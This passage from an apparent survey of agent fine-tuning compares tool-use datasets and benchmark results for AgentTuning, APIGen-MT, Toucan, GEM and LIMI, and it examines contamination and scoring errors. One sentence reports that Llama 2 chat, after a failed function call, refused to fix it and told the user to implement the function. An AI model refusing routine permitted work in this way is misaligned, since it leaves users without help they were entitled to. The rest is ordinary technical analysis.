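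The researchers also made 8,000 examples in which the right response is not to call a tool. They took finished examples, removed a tool or a required parameter that the answer depended on, and replaced the answer with an empty call or a short explanation.

The released APIGen dataset contains about 60,000 examples from the two strongest teachers, DeepSeek-V2 and Mixtral 8x22B. Training on APIGen data raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder's score on the June 2024 Berkeley leaderboard from 40.4% to 85.7%, ahead of GPT-4o at 82.9%. The fine-tuned models are called xLAM. Adding the rejected examples back to the training set lowered scores, especially for a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model. But every APIGen example ends after a single request, as did every question on the leaderboard at that time.

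### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

The 2024 leaderboard had about 2,000 questions. Some gave the model one tool and required one call, others gave it several tools to choose from, and others required several calls at once. Another group tested whether the model abstained when no tool fit. Version 2 added "live" questions submitted by real users, and version 3 added 800 multi-turn tasks, in which a user makes a series of requests and the model works in a small simulated software environment whose state changes as it acts. These tasks come in four groups of 200: ordinary tasks, tasks where a needed tool is missing, tasks where the user leaves out a needed detail, and tasks with very long tool results. The overall score is a weighted average, so a model can score well overall while doing very poorly on the multi-turn tasks.

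ToolACE-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, is an extreme case. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its leaderboard scores from April 2025. It got 87.5% on the standard single-turn questions, level with GPT-4o, but only 7.75% on the multi-turn tasks, where GPT-4o got 41%. Compounding errors cannot explain such a large gap, because a model that got each call right 87.5% of the time would need a chain of 19 calls for its score to fall that far.

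The training data is a more likely explanation. To make the ToolACE dataset, several language models act out conversations about invented tools, and two layers of checks, as *HyFunc* (2026) describes them, filter the results. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, count 11,300 public examples, of which only 509 have more than one user turn. The public examples are only part of the full dataset, and according to *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025), ToolACE lacks nested calls. A later version of the model, ToolACE-2-8B, reached 36.9% on the multi-turn tasks. (Safety researchers have also fine-tuned models on ToolACE to see whether harmless tool training weakens refusals.)

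### Simulated customers

To learn conversation, a model needs examples that include a user. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, who knows what they want but not which tools exist. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel two orders and change a third. A competent agent looks up the account by email and, when that fails, asks for a name and ZIP code. It then checks that each order is still pending and asks the customer to confirm before making the changes.

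A τ-bench score depends partly on the simulated customer. Over five runs of the shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 57.4% to 65.2%. Prabhakar and colleagues made the customer more reliable by having its model write four candidate replies and pick the best. GPT-4o's average rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, although the agent had not changed. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

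The same Salesforce researchers built APIGen-MT inside τ-bench's retail and airline environments, which have a total of 28 tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 drafted a blueprint for each task, containing the customer's goal, the correct database changes and the facts the customer should hear. Software ran the changes and tested them against the company's policy, which the researchers had turned into code. A panel of models then voted on whether the changes met the customer's goal. Sending failed blueprints back with criticism raised the success rate from 28% to 70%.

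In a separate step, one model played the customer and revealed the details gradually, while GPT-4o played the agent. The researchers kept a conversation only if the final database and the agent's answers matched the blueprint. This check is much stronger than asking a model whether the conversation looks right.

They released 5,000 conversations, which average seven tool calls each. Training on this data together with the original APIGen examples and other agent data raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on τ-bench from 38.2% to 56.2%, above GPT-4o's 52.9%. Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 24.7% to 54.6%. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the 70B model scored 75.1%. But the training data used τ-bench's own tools, policies and database, so the gains on that test don't measure how well the models would perform at another company.

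### Real servers and ordinary text

Toucan went back to real tools. Its developers, at the University of Washington and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, used servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to software. They started with about 2,800 servers and kept the 495 that worked remotely without an account. Five models wrote tasks, and three open-weight teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) carried them out, producing 1.5 million trajectories, by far the largest collection discussed here. Excluding servers that need an account made the data much easier to collect but left out common workplace tools such as GitHub and Notion.

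Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues trained on 119,300 of the best trajectories. In a third of these, the right response was to make no call. Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 61.7% to 70.5% on the leaderboard overall and from 26.4% to 46.5% on its multi-turn tasks. It gained less on τ-bench, from 38.8% to 42.3%.

They also added the types of data one at a time to a 14-billion-parameter model. Training only on single-turn trajectories raised its leaderboard score from 57.7% to 60.2% but cut its success rate in τ-bench's shop from 44.5% to 37.0%, a drop that a developer testing only with the leaderboard would have missed. The shop score rose above its starting point, to 48.5%, only after they added multi-turn conversations.

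In January 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues at Renmin University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan published *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, which generates training data without real tools. Their method, GEM, starts from ordinary web text, which contains many procedures, such as how to claim back a hospital bill. About 14% of the 250,000 passages they sampled described a process with several steps. GEM extracts the steps and invents tools that could carry them out. A teacher model, GLM-4.6, then writes the entire conversation at once, including the user's messages and the tools' results, and rewrites it to make it harder. A program checks the format, and another model rejects any call with an argument the conversation doesn't support. Applied strictly, this rule would reject APIGen's "Celsius" call.

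GEM doesn't execute its tool calls, so the invented results could be quite unrealistic. Even so, training on 10,000 of these conversations raised Qwen3-32B's score on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks from 28.4% to 44.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 38.9%. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 18.0% to 30.3%.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues measured untrained Qwen3-32B at 43.1% on the same multi-turn tasks, nearly 15 points higher than the GEM group's score. Their τ-bench score for Qwen 2.5 32B was 14 points above the one in *APIGen-MT*. Gains measured within a single paper are much safer to use than differences between papers.

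### Open models in late 2026

By 2026, the scores of open and closed models had come to overlap on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. In the GEM group's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 37.4%, between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

In the newest results, from October 2026, Hu and colleagues argue that a successful trajectory can still teach the wrong thing. If the teacher model uses an order number that isn't in the visible conversation, the student model learns to guess order numbers. They therefore train only on decisions that the visible conversation justifies. When a call fails, the error stays in the text, but only the recovery counts towards the loss. Recoveries appeared in only 10% of the 34,772 trajectories they had collected, so they built new tasks to produce more.

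They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on 11,600 to 19,900 trajectories each. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 36.4% to 75.5% on average across τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two closed models from late 2025, have published scores of 77.0% and 79.4%. Fine-tuning can therefore bring a fairly small open model close to the best closed models of about a year earlier on this kind of task.

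This result has some weaknesses. The training data included τ-bench's airline tasks. The Qwen models' τ²-bench scores move in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, which suggests that each domain had only 20 to 40 tasks. Each model attempted each task once. The gains were also much smaller on the Berkeley leaderboard than on the two customer-service tests. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the published averages imply a gain of at most 8 points on the leaderboard, compared with 41 on the customer-service tests.

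### How far the skill carries over

The ability to read a tool's description and write a correct call seems to carry over well to unfamiliar tools. On the repaired version of ToolBench, ToolLLaMA solved 44.5% of new single-tool tasks for tools it had trained on, 48.9% for new tools in familiar categories and 49.6% for tools in entirely new categories. On Gorilla's catalogue, which was not in its training data, it wrote 86% to 89% of the calls correctly when given the right page of documentation, compared with 89% to 94% for the version of Gorilla trained with documentation.

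Conversational skill transfers less reliably. Xu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B separately on several of these datasets, using a sample of 50,000 conversations for Toucan.

| Training data | Leaderboard, multi-turn | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 21.0% | 43.2% |
| APIGen-MT | 29.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Toucan | 35.0% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| GEM | 44.9% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

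APIGen-MT helped a great deal in the airline setting, one of the two it was built in, but added only about a point on the leaderboard. GEM improved all three scores without using any of the tests' tools. This may be because its conversations deliberately include ambiguous requests, refusals of impossible requests and recoveries from errors, which occur with any set of tools. But GEM's developers ran this comparison themselves and used a newer teacher model than the other two datasets did, so using web text as a source may explain only part of the improvement.

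A retest by Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Simia, another public dataset, contains simulated conversations set in τ-bench's shop and airline. Training on it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 45% to 62.5% on τ²-bench's shop tasks and from 10% to 50% on its airline tasks. On the telecoms tasks, which Simia does not cover, the score fell from 20% to 15%.

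## AgentTuning: 1,866 recorded tasks turn a chat model into an agent

Most of the fine-tunes described so far taught models one kind of tool use, and the skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. In *AgentTuning* (October 2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI tried to teach agent work in general. They recorded GPT-4 working on six very different kinds of task, mixed the recordings with ordinary conversations and trained Llama 2 on the mixture. They called the recordings AgentInstruct and the trained models AgentLM. The models improved greatly on the six tasks and noticeably on six others held out of training. In the group's own comparison runs, however, nearly all of the smaller models' improvement on the held-out tasks came from the conversations.

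### Recording GPT-4 at work

The six tasks came from AgentBench, an agent benchmark published the same year. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around a house described in text, for example to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description and a price limit. The other four tasks are navigating websites (Mind2Web), querying a knowledge graph, working at a Linux command line and operating a database.

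Four of the tasks had existing training sets of instructions. For the Linux tasks, GPT-4 wrote problems, each with a reference solution and a checking script, and a separate copy of GPT-4 tried to solve them. The database instructions came partly from the same method and partly from BIRD, a collection of questions with correct database queries. Together, these sources gave 35,341 instructions.

GPT-4 then attempted the tasks, writing out a thought before every action. Each attempt earned a reward between 0 and 1, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those that earned a 1. They lowered the minimum to two thirds for Mind2Web, where GPT-4 did badly and where GPT-3.5 had made some of the attempts to save money. The 1,866 trajectories they kept average 5.2 turns. In some of the database trajectories, GPT-4 wrote only the thoughts, after the researchers had run BIRD's correct query themselves.

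Only 5% of the instructions produced a trajectory that passed the filter, largely because Mind2Web supplied two thirds of the instructions but only 122 of those trajectories. Outside Mind2Web the rate was about 15%, and in ALFWorld it was 35%.

Zeng and colleagues combined results into a score on which 1.0 is the average of the models they tested. Filtering the trajectories raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the trained tasks and from 0.47 to 0.65 on the held-out ones.

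### The mixture

The training loss has one term for each kind of data:

J(θ) = − η · E_agent[log P(y | x; θ)] − (1 − η) · E_chat[log P(y | x; θ)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the model's next response, and E is an average over the trajectories or the chats. (The paper omits the minus signs, although it describes J as a loss to minimize.) The share of agent data, η, was 0.2. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 on the 7B model and picked the one that did best on the held-out tasks. Because those tasks influenced the training, the held-out scores are slightly inflated.

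The chat data consisted of about 60,800 conversations between people and ChatGPT, taken from the ShareGPT collection. Because there were far fewer trajectories, the average trajectory came up in training about eight times as often as the average conversation.

One pass through the trajectories in this mixture processes at most 38 million tokens. For the 70B model, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $22 of computing at $2 per H100-hour. Even ten passes would probably have cost much less than running GPT-4 on thousands of tasks.

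### Results on trained and held-out tasks

Each cell below gives the score of Llama 2 chat before and after training. Most of the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task | 7B | 13B | 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained:* ALFWorld | 2.0 → 84.0 | 2.0 → 76.0 | 6.0 → 86.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | 4.4 → 63.6 | 7.2 → 70.8 | 1.5 → 64.9 | 58.6 |
| Mind2Web | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.3 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 13.5 | 22.6 |
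| Knowledge graph | 0.0 → 18.1 | 0.0 → 26.8 | 0.0 → 47.0 | 52.1 |
| Linux | 8.3 → 17.4 | 9.0 → 18.1 | 9.0 → 21.5 | 36.8 |
| Database | 0.3 → 30.6 | 1.3 → 33.7 | 9.3 → 37.7 | 33.7 |
| *Held out:* science experiments | 5.9 → 13.7 | 6.4 → 18.0 | 7.9 → 20.8 | 36.4 |
| Simple web tasks (MiniWoB++) | 0.0 → 28.9 | 19.6 → 31.1 | 0.7 → 60.7 | 69.4 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena) | 1.2 → 0.7 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 3.8 | 6.3 |
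| Questions with search (HotpotQA) | 22.6 → 22.3 | 25.2 → 29.6 | 37.5 → 41.6 | 52.1 |
| Planning without feedback (ReWOO) | 48.3 → 50.9 | 48.7 → 55.7 | 55.1 → 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Card game | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 23.5 | 50.0 |
| **Combined, trained** | 0.19 → 1.96 | 0.20 → 2.11 | 0.27 → 2.55 | 2.75 |
| **Combined, held out** | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 1.40 | 2.13 |

In ALFWorld the 7B model beat its teacher, which is possible because it learned only from the teacher's successes. But the margin was just three of 50 tasks, and the researchers found that six of the 50 closely resembled training examples. Later measurements of the same model were lower. *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported 63.4% on 134 ALFWorld tasks, and *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported only 5%, apparently on 20 tasks.

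Gains on the held-out tasks were smaller and less even. For the 7B model, more than half of the combined gain came from MiniWoB++, and two of the six scores fell slightly. The combined score also magnifies small changes on hard tests, so for the 70B model, a rise on WebArena from 0.6% to 3.8% counted almost as much as a rise in the card game from 5% to 23.5%. But the 70B model improved on all six held-out tasks and came close to GPT-3.5's combined score of 1.49. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding changed little at any model size.

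### How much the conversations did

To separate the effects of the two kinds of data, Zeng and colleagues also trained models on each kind alone. These are the combined held-out scores:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

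At 7B, training on conversations alone produced about nine tenths of the mixture's gain on held-out tasks. At 13B, it did slightly better than the mixture. Only the 70B model clearly benefited from adding the trajectories, which raised its score from 0.98 to 1.40. Its improvement was 176% with the mixture and about 90% with conversations alone. Zeng and colleagues suspect that agent skills generalize well only above a certain model size, but only the 70B result supports this.

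Training on trajectories alone left the smaller models with almost no ability to do unfamiliar tasks. It also cut the 7B model's combined score on general tests to 0.22, about a third of the score from training on the mixture, though its score on the trained agent tasks stayed high at 1.34. The model had learned the six training environments but lost much of its ability to follow other instructions.

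Song and colleagues found the same damage to general abilities with a much larger dataset. Training Llama 2 7B without any chat data cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 48.3% to 23.1%, about the same as guessing. Adding 10% chat data prevented nearly all of this loss. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they found that training on trajectories alone improved performance on held-out agent tasks, probably because their trajectories covered 16 tasks instead of six. They also found that too much chat data hurt, and settled on 80% trajectories, 10% conversations and 10% code. The best share of trajectories evidently depends on how varied they are, so 0.2 won't suit every dataset.

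AgentTuning also tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model with no agent training. It averaged 25.6% on the held-out tasks, ahead of AgentLM-13B at 23.3%. At 7B, AgentLM was well ahead of Vicuna.

### Did training activate an existing ability?

Zeng and colleagues argue that Llama 2 could already do agent work and that training "activated" this ability. As evidence, they analyzed failures on three of the trained tasks and found that Llama 2 often made elementary errors, such as choosing an action that did not exist or repeating itself. In one knowledge-graph task, the 70B chat model got an error from a function call, refused to correct it and told the user to implement the function. These elementary errors became much rarer after training.

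This analysis can't settle the question, because a model that had memorized the valid actions in WebShop would also stop choosing invalid ones. The comparison runs are better evidence. Training on conversations alone raised the 70B model's score on the six tasks used in AgentTuning's training from 0.27 to 0.99, even though the training data for this run included no trajectories from those tasks. The model must already have had much of the ability, and mainly needed to get better at following instructions.

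Gu and colleagues retested the AgentLM models after changing only the names of the actions, such as replacing "click" with "press". The prompt still described what each action did. AgentLM-13B's WebShop score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with meaningless names, while GPT-3.5's score rose slightly under both changes. If the trajectories had taught AgentLM-13B how to shop online, new action names should not have lowered its score so much.

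The same 13B model, however, did as well as before on the renamed database tasks, while the 70B model dropped from 42 to 2 with synonyms. When Gu and colleagues offered models the old and new names side by side, AgentLM-13B chose the old names by about 15 to 1 in ALFWorld but showed no preference in WebShop, so reliance on familiar names may not fully explain its collapse there.

Newer models keep more of the skill. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on trajectories from another collection, AgentGym. Its WebShop score rose from 11 to 86 and stayed above 80 under new names. In ALFWorld, however, the training raised its score from 46% to 51% with the original names but lowered it from about 50% to 37% with new ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes a similar failure in puzzle games, where fine-tuned models kept following the training instructions after the instructions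 changed.

Researchers still disagree about what SFT teaches. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study that substantially improved a model's reasoning with just ten examples whose content was corrupted, which suggests that the model learned mostly format. Other studies in the survey find that SFT extends what a model can do. In AgentTuning, the conversations seem to have activated abilities the model already had. The trajectories made the model much more familiar with six environments, and the 70B model's extra gain on held-out tasks is the best sign that they did more than that.

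### More trajectories or better ones

Hundreds of trajectories can be enough for a single narrow task. In *FireAct*, published the same month as AgentTuning, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer HotpotQA questions with Google search. With 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 14.8% to 26.2%, and the 13B model's rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, higher than GPT-3.5 scored without fine-tuning. With 100 or 200 trajectories, the Llama models did not even learn the format. Most runs used LoRA on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and a pass through the data took about a minute and a half. Full fine-tuning raised the 7B model's score to 30.2% but needed four A100s.

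The skill carried over to similar questions but hardly at all to yes/no or multiple-choice ones. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) later reran the recipe with less favorable results. With 162 trajectories, the fine-tuned agent did worse on HotpotQA than an agent with six examples in its prompt, and with 512, the two performed roughly the same.

AgentBank, by Song and colleagues, tested the effect of more data, with 51,287 trajectories. On held-out tasks, its 7B model averaged 29.5%, compared with 21.9% for AgentLM-7B, and its 13B model averaged 35.5%, compared with 23.3% for AgentLM-13B. This improvement took 27 times as many trajectories as AgentTuning used, and the gains from adding more were flattening by the end. Stronger starting models, such as Llama 3, also gained less.

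To get so many trajectories, Song and colleagues had to keep some of the tasks that GPT-4 failed. For some of these, they showed GPT-4 its failed attempt and the correct answer, asked for a new trajectory and ran it to check that it worked. For others, they converted published solutions into trajectories. They argue that keeping only GPT-4's successes fills the training set with easy tasks. That is plausible, but it made little difference in their own test on WebShop, where a model trained on AgentInstruct's trajectories scored 62.4 and one trained on theirs scored 62.8.

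The written reasoning mattered more. When AgentTuning removed it from the training data, the 7B model did about as well on the tasks it was trained on, but its average score on held-out tasks fell from 29.5% to 22.8%.

Better selection can improve a dataset without enlarging it, though the evidence on filtering is mixed. Shen and colleagues later found that checking trajectories for correctness hardly mattered for coding agents. LIMI, a 2025 project, trained on only 78 examples. Another approach is to edit each trajectory. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 6,196 trajectories in which agents used tools to answer questions about images. They had GPT-5.4 mark which rounds produced something that a later round used, then deleted rounds whose results went unused.

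| Training data for Qwen3-VL-30B | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 8,977 |
| Original trajectories | 48.4% | 20,940 |
| Dead ends removed | 50.0% | 14,657 |
| Dead ends removed, parallel rounds merged and reworded | 48.1% | 10,977 |
| Rounds deleted on a model's judgment | 44.3% | 19,540 |

The 1.7-point gain could be chance on a test of 1,101 questions, but the token savings are large. The last row shows that careless editing can remove the entire benefit of training. In that case, the model doing the editing judged rounds one by one, without tracing which rounds depended on others.

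Removing failures is not always wise, however. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) used training trajectories that deliberately contain mistakes followed by corrections, and left the mistakes out of the loss. It compared the result with *Agent-FLAN* (2024), a successor to AgentTuning, using Llama 3 8B for both. Agent-FLAN did better in ALFWorld, which was in its training data, at 67.2% against 44.8%. But when ALFWorld's actions were reworded in five different ways, Agent-FLAN's success rate ranged from 1.5% to 52.2%, while AgentRefine's never fell below 44.8%. AgentRefine also did better on all four tasks that neither had trained on. A mistake followed by a correction shows the student model how to recover, whereas a dead end that the agent abandons is probably just noise.

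The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher to generate 10,000 trajectories from each of 95 task sources, then trained Qwen3-8B on each set. Each run took 160 GPU-hours, or about $320 at $2 an hour. Scores on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. AgentTuning's Linux tasks ranked last overall, and the model trained on them scored 0% on that test, compared with about 5% for Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning. One likely reason is that these tasks are short. GPT-4 needed fewer than four turns on average, and Raoof and colleagues got better results when they dropped trajectories with fewer than five turns.

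More training data still helped when the tasks were varied enough. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories and raised its average score on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Expanding the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by repeating the same tasks had added almost nothing. Scores kept rising only after they used a model to reword the smallest set of tasks, which turned fewer than a thousand problems into more than 21,000.

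## LIMI: what 78 examples did and did not add

Raoof and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories to roughly double a model's average score on agent tests. Earlier, in September 2025, *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency", by Xiao, Jiang and colleagues) had fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on only 78. The score of this open-weight model from Zhipu AI, which has 355 billion parameters, rose from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench. The paper concludes that agent skills come from carefully chosen examples and not from large amounts of data. VentureBeat reported that the new model had beaten one trained on 10,000 examples, 128 times as many.

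The gain was large on AgencyBench, which closely resembled the training data, and small on other tests. The experiment did not compare 78 examples with a larger set of the same kind.

### The 78 trajectories

Two earlier projects with small datasets inspired LIMI. LIMA had taught a model to follow instructions with 1,000 examples, and LIMO had improved mathematical reasoning with 817. Developers and researchers supplied 60 of LIMI's 78 requests from their own work. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote several thousand usable requests based on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) in popular GitHub repositories. The team picked the 18 that best suited LIMI's two subjects, collaborative programming and research.

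Four doctoral students then worked through the requests with GPT-5 in a command-line scaffold called SII CLI. They gave feedback and clarifications along the way, and they repeated each request until an attempt succeeded. The resulting trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Together they contain

78 × 42,400 ≈ 3.3 million tokens,

or about as much text as 25 novels. By the estimate in the previous section, AgentTuning's 1,866 trajectories held at most 7.6 million tokens. Measured this way, LIMI's dataset is at least 40% as large, although it has only 4% as many examples.

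Training on so little text takes little computation. GLM-4.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so one pass through the data takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than half an hour on a single H100. Memory is the bigger obstacle, since updating all 355 billion parameters would require about 5.7 terabytes, the combined memory of 71 H100s. The students' time and the discarded attempts probably cost more than the training.

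### The result on AgencyBench

The 2025 version of AgencyBench has ten tasks, four in programming and six in research, and each consists of several subtasks. One task is to build a web version of Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. The agent draws the board, then adds win detection, undo and replay, a simple computer opponent and finally a strong one that must choose its move within a time limit.

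A model gets up to three rounds to complete a request. The headline score averages three measures of the same runs. The share of requirements met in the first response rose from 37.8% to 71.7%, and the share of requests completed within three rounds rose from 47.4% to 74.6%. The third measure, which rewards finishing with rounds to spare, rose from 50.0% to 74.2%. There are only ten tasks, so the gain amounts to about three tasks.

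Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing datasets. The last column below is the unweighted average of the seven scores they report on other benchmarks, all measured in SII CLI.

| Training data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | Seven other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |
| AFM, web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
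| AFM, coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |

The abstract reports a 53.7% improvement over the model trained on 10,000 examples, which is a relative gain. The absolute difference is 25.7 percentage points, though the paper in one place gives it as 53.7 percentage points.

### How closely the test matched the training

GAIR, the Shanghai research lab behind LIMI, also developed AgencyBench and SII CLI. It used SII CLI both to collect the training trajectories and to run the agents on the test. The training requests covered the same two subjects as the test. Several research requests came from the group's own papers, including one that introduced the DynToM dataset, and one of the ten test tasks is to compare models on DynToM. The paper also uses the Gomoku project, another test task, as an example of a good training request. This doesn't prove the model trained on it, since the paper may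 have borrowed the task only as an illustration, but anyone can check the public training data.

The other benchmarks are a better measure of the model's general gains. Xiao and colleagues ran them with and without SII CLI.

| Test | GLM-4.5, in SII CLI | LIMI, in SII CLI | GLM-4.5, without | LIMI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 28.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| τ²-bench shop | 36.8 | 45.6 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
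| Data science (DS-1000) | 33.6 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 79.6 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Scientific code, whole problems | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Scientific code, single steps | 25.3 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| **Plain average** | **42.1** | **45.6** | **48.7** | **49.7** |

The published averages make the improvement in SII CLI look much larger, at 57.2 for LIMI against 43.0 for GLM-4.5. They appear in a table of "generalization" benchmarks but also include the three AgencyBench measures. Averaging all ten numbers gives exactly 43.0 for GLM-4.5. For LIMI it gives 54.0, so the printed 57.2 seems to be a mistake as well. (Without SII CLI, the paper prints 50.0 for LIMI, slightly above the 49.7 that its columns give.)

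The same mix-up affects the claim that SII CLI adds 7.2 points to LIMI's performance, which compares an average that includes AgencyBench with one that doesn't. On the seven scores available with and without SII CLI, both LIMI and GLM-4.5 did worse with the scaffold, but LIMI's scores dropped less. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, SII CLI lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost 16 points and LIMI's by only 3.5, and GLM-4.5 was ahead without it. Much of LIMI's 3.4-point lead with SII CLI therefore seems to come from its scores dropping less with the scaffold, since the lead shrinks to about one point without it.

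### How much the starting model mattered

GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent before it was fine-tuned on the 78 trajectories. Xiao and colleagues write that the model's developers relied on large-scale synthetic data and a great deal of computation.

The lab later tried the same data on weaker models. The Qwen3 results below come from GAIR's model card on Hugging Face. Their averages on other tests may not cover the same seven scores.

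| Starting model | AgencyBench, before → after | Other tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.6 → 8.6 | 28.3 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 → 10.6 | 31.2 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 → 20.5 | 35.2 → 37.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 17.0 → 34.3 | 40.2 → 41.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (355B) | 45.1 → 73.5 | 42.1 → 45.6 |

The examples don't seem to have taught the skill from scratch, since they should then have helped the weaker models more. After training on them, Qwen3-32B still scored less than half of what GLM-4.5 scored without them. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compared several generations of Qwen models and found that agent behaviour depended mainly on how much their developers had emphasized reasoning and agent work throughout training.

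A change of scaffold can also move scores by a similar amount without any training. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark with 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, which take about 90 tool calls on average, and ran the same models in three scaffolds on ten of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the lab's own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's. GLM-4.6, the successor to LIMI's starting model, rose from 33.6% to 44.2% with the same switch, while Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 50.5% to 37.7% in OpenAI's scaffold. Ten scenarios are few, but swings of 10 to 20 points suggest that a model can score well below its ability in an unfamiliar scaffold. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, likewise found that the agent performed substantially worse when its training data used a different tool-call format from the one it worked in.

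The most plausible reading is that a few dozen long examples can adapt a capable model to a particular scaffold and way of working. This is close to AgentTuning's idea of activating an existing ability, and it is a weaker claim than saying that 78 examples created the ability. The result is still useful, because a company that wants an open-weight model to work well with its in-house tools may need only a small, carefully made dataset. LIMI's training also did little harm elsewhere, whereas both AFM datasets left GLM-4.5 worse on other tests.

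### Fewer examples or better ones

The comparison with 10,000 examples cannot show that less data is better, because the datasets differ in their teachers, tasks, scaffolds and length as well as in size. The smallest of the three other datasets, CC-Bench, has only 260 examples, and the model trained on it did worst on AgencyBench. Testing the claim would have required training on, say, 20, 78 and 500 trajectories of the same kind.

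No outside group appears to have repeated the LIMI experiment. The closest thing to a replication is *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which comes from the same lab and contains the best evidence for the lab's view. *daVinci-Agency* built tasks from chains of up to five related pull requests, so that the agent had to continue from its own earlier code. GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories, with no stronger teacher, and graded its code against what the real developers had written. Training GLM-4.6 on 239 of these trajectories, which average 85,000 tokens, raised the average of its six test scores from 44.1% to 47.5%.

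When the researchers instead trained GLM-4.6 on 2,786 trajectories that each covered a single pull request, its average fell to 31.5%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified dropped from 60.8% to 16.6%. The tasks in the two datasets came from much the same source, so the kind of example clearly mattered a great deal. But the datasets also differed in the number and length of their examples, and such a steep drop suggests the larger one damaged skills the model already had. The benefit of the 239 chains was modest and depended on the starting model, since Qwen3-32B gained only 1.2 points. Nearly half of GLM-4.6's gain came from a test of scientific coding, where the 2,786 single-request examples helped just as much.

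Training on 66,000 SWE-smith trajectories also lowered GLM-4.6's SWE-bench Verified score, to 40.4%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) cites an earlier result in which SWE-smith's creators used their data to raise a much weaker model to 40.2%. The similar scores may be a coincidence, but they are consistent with imitation pulling a model towards the level of its examples, in which case the same dataset could improve a weak model and degrade a strong one.

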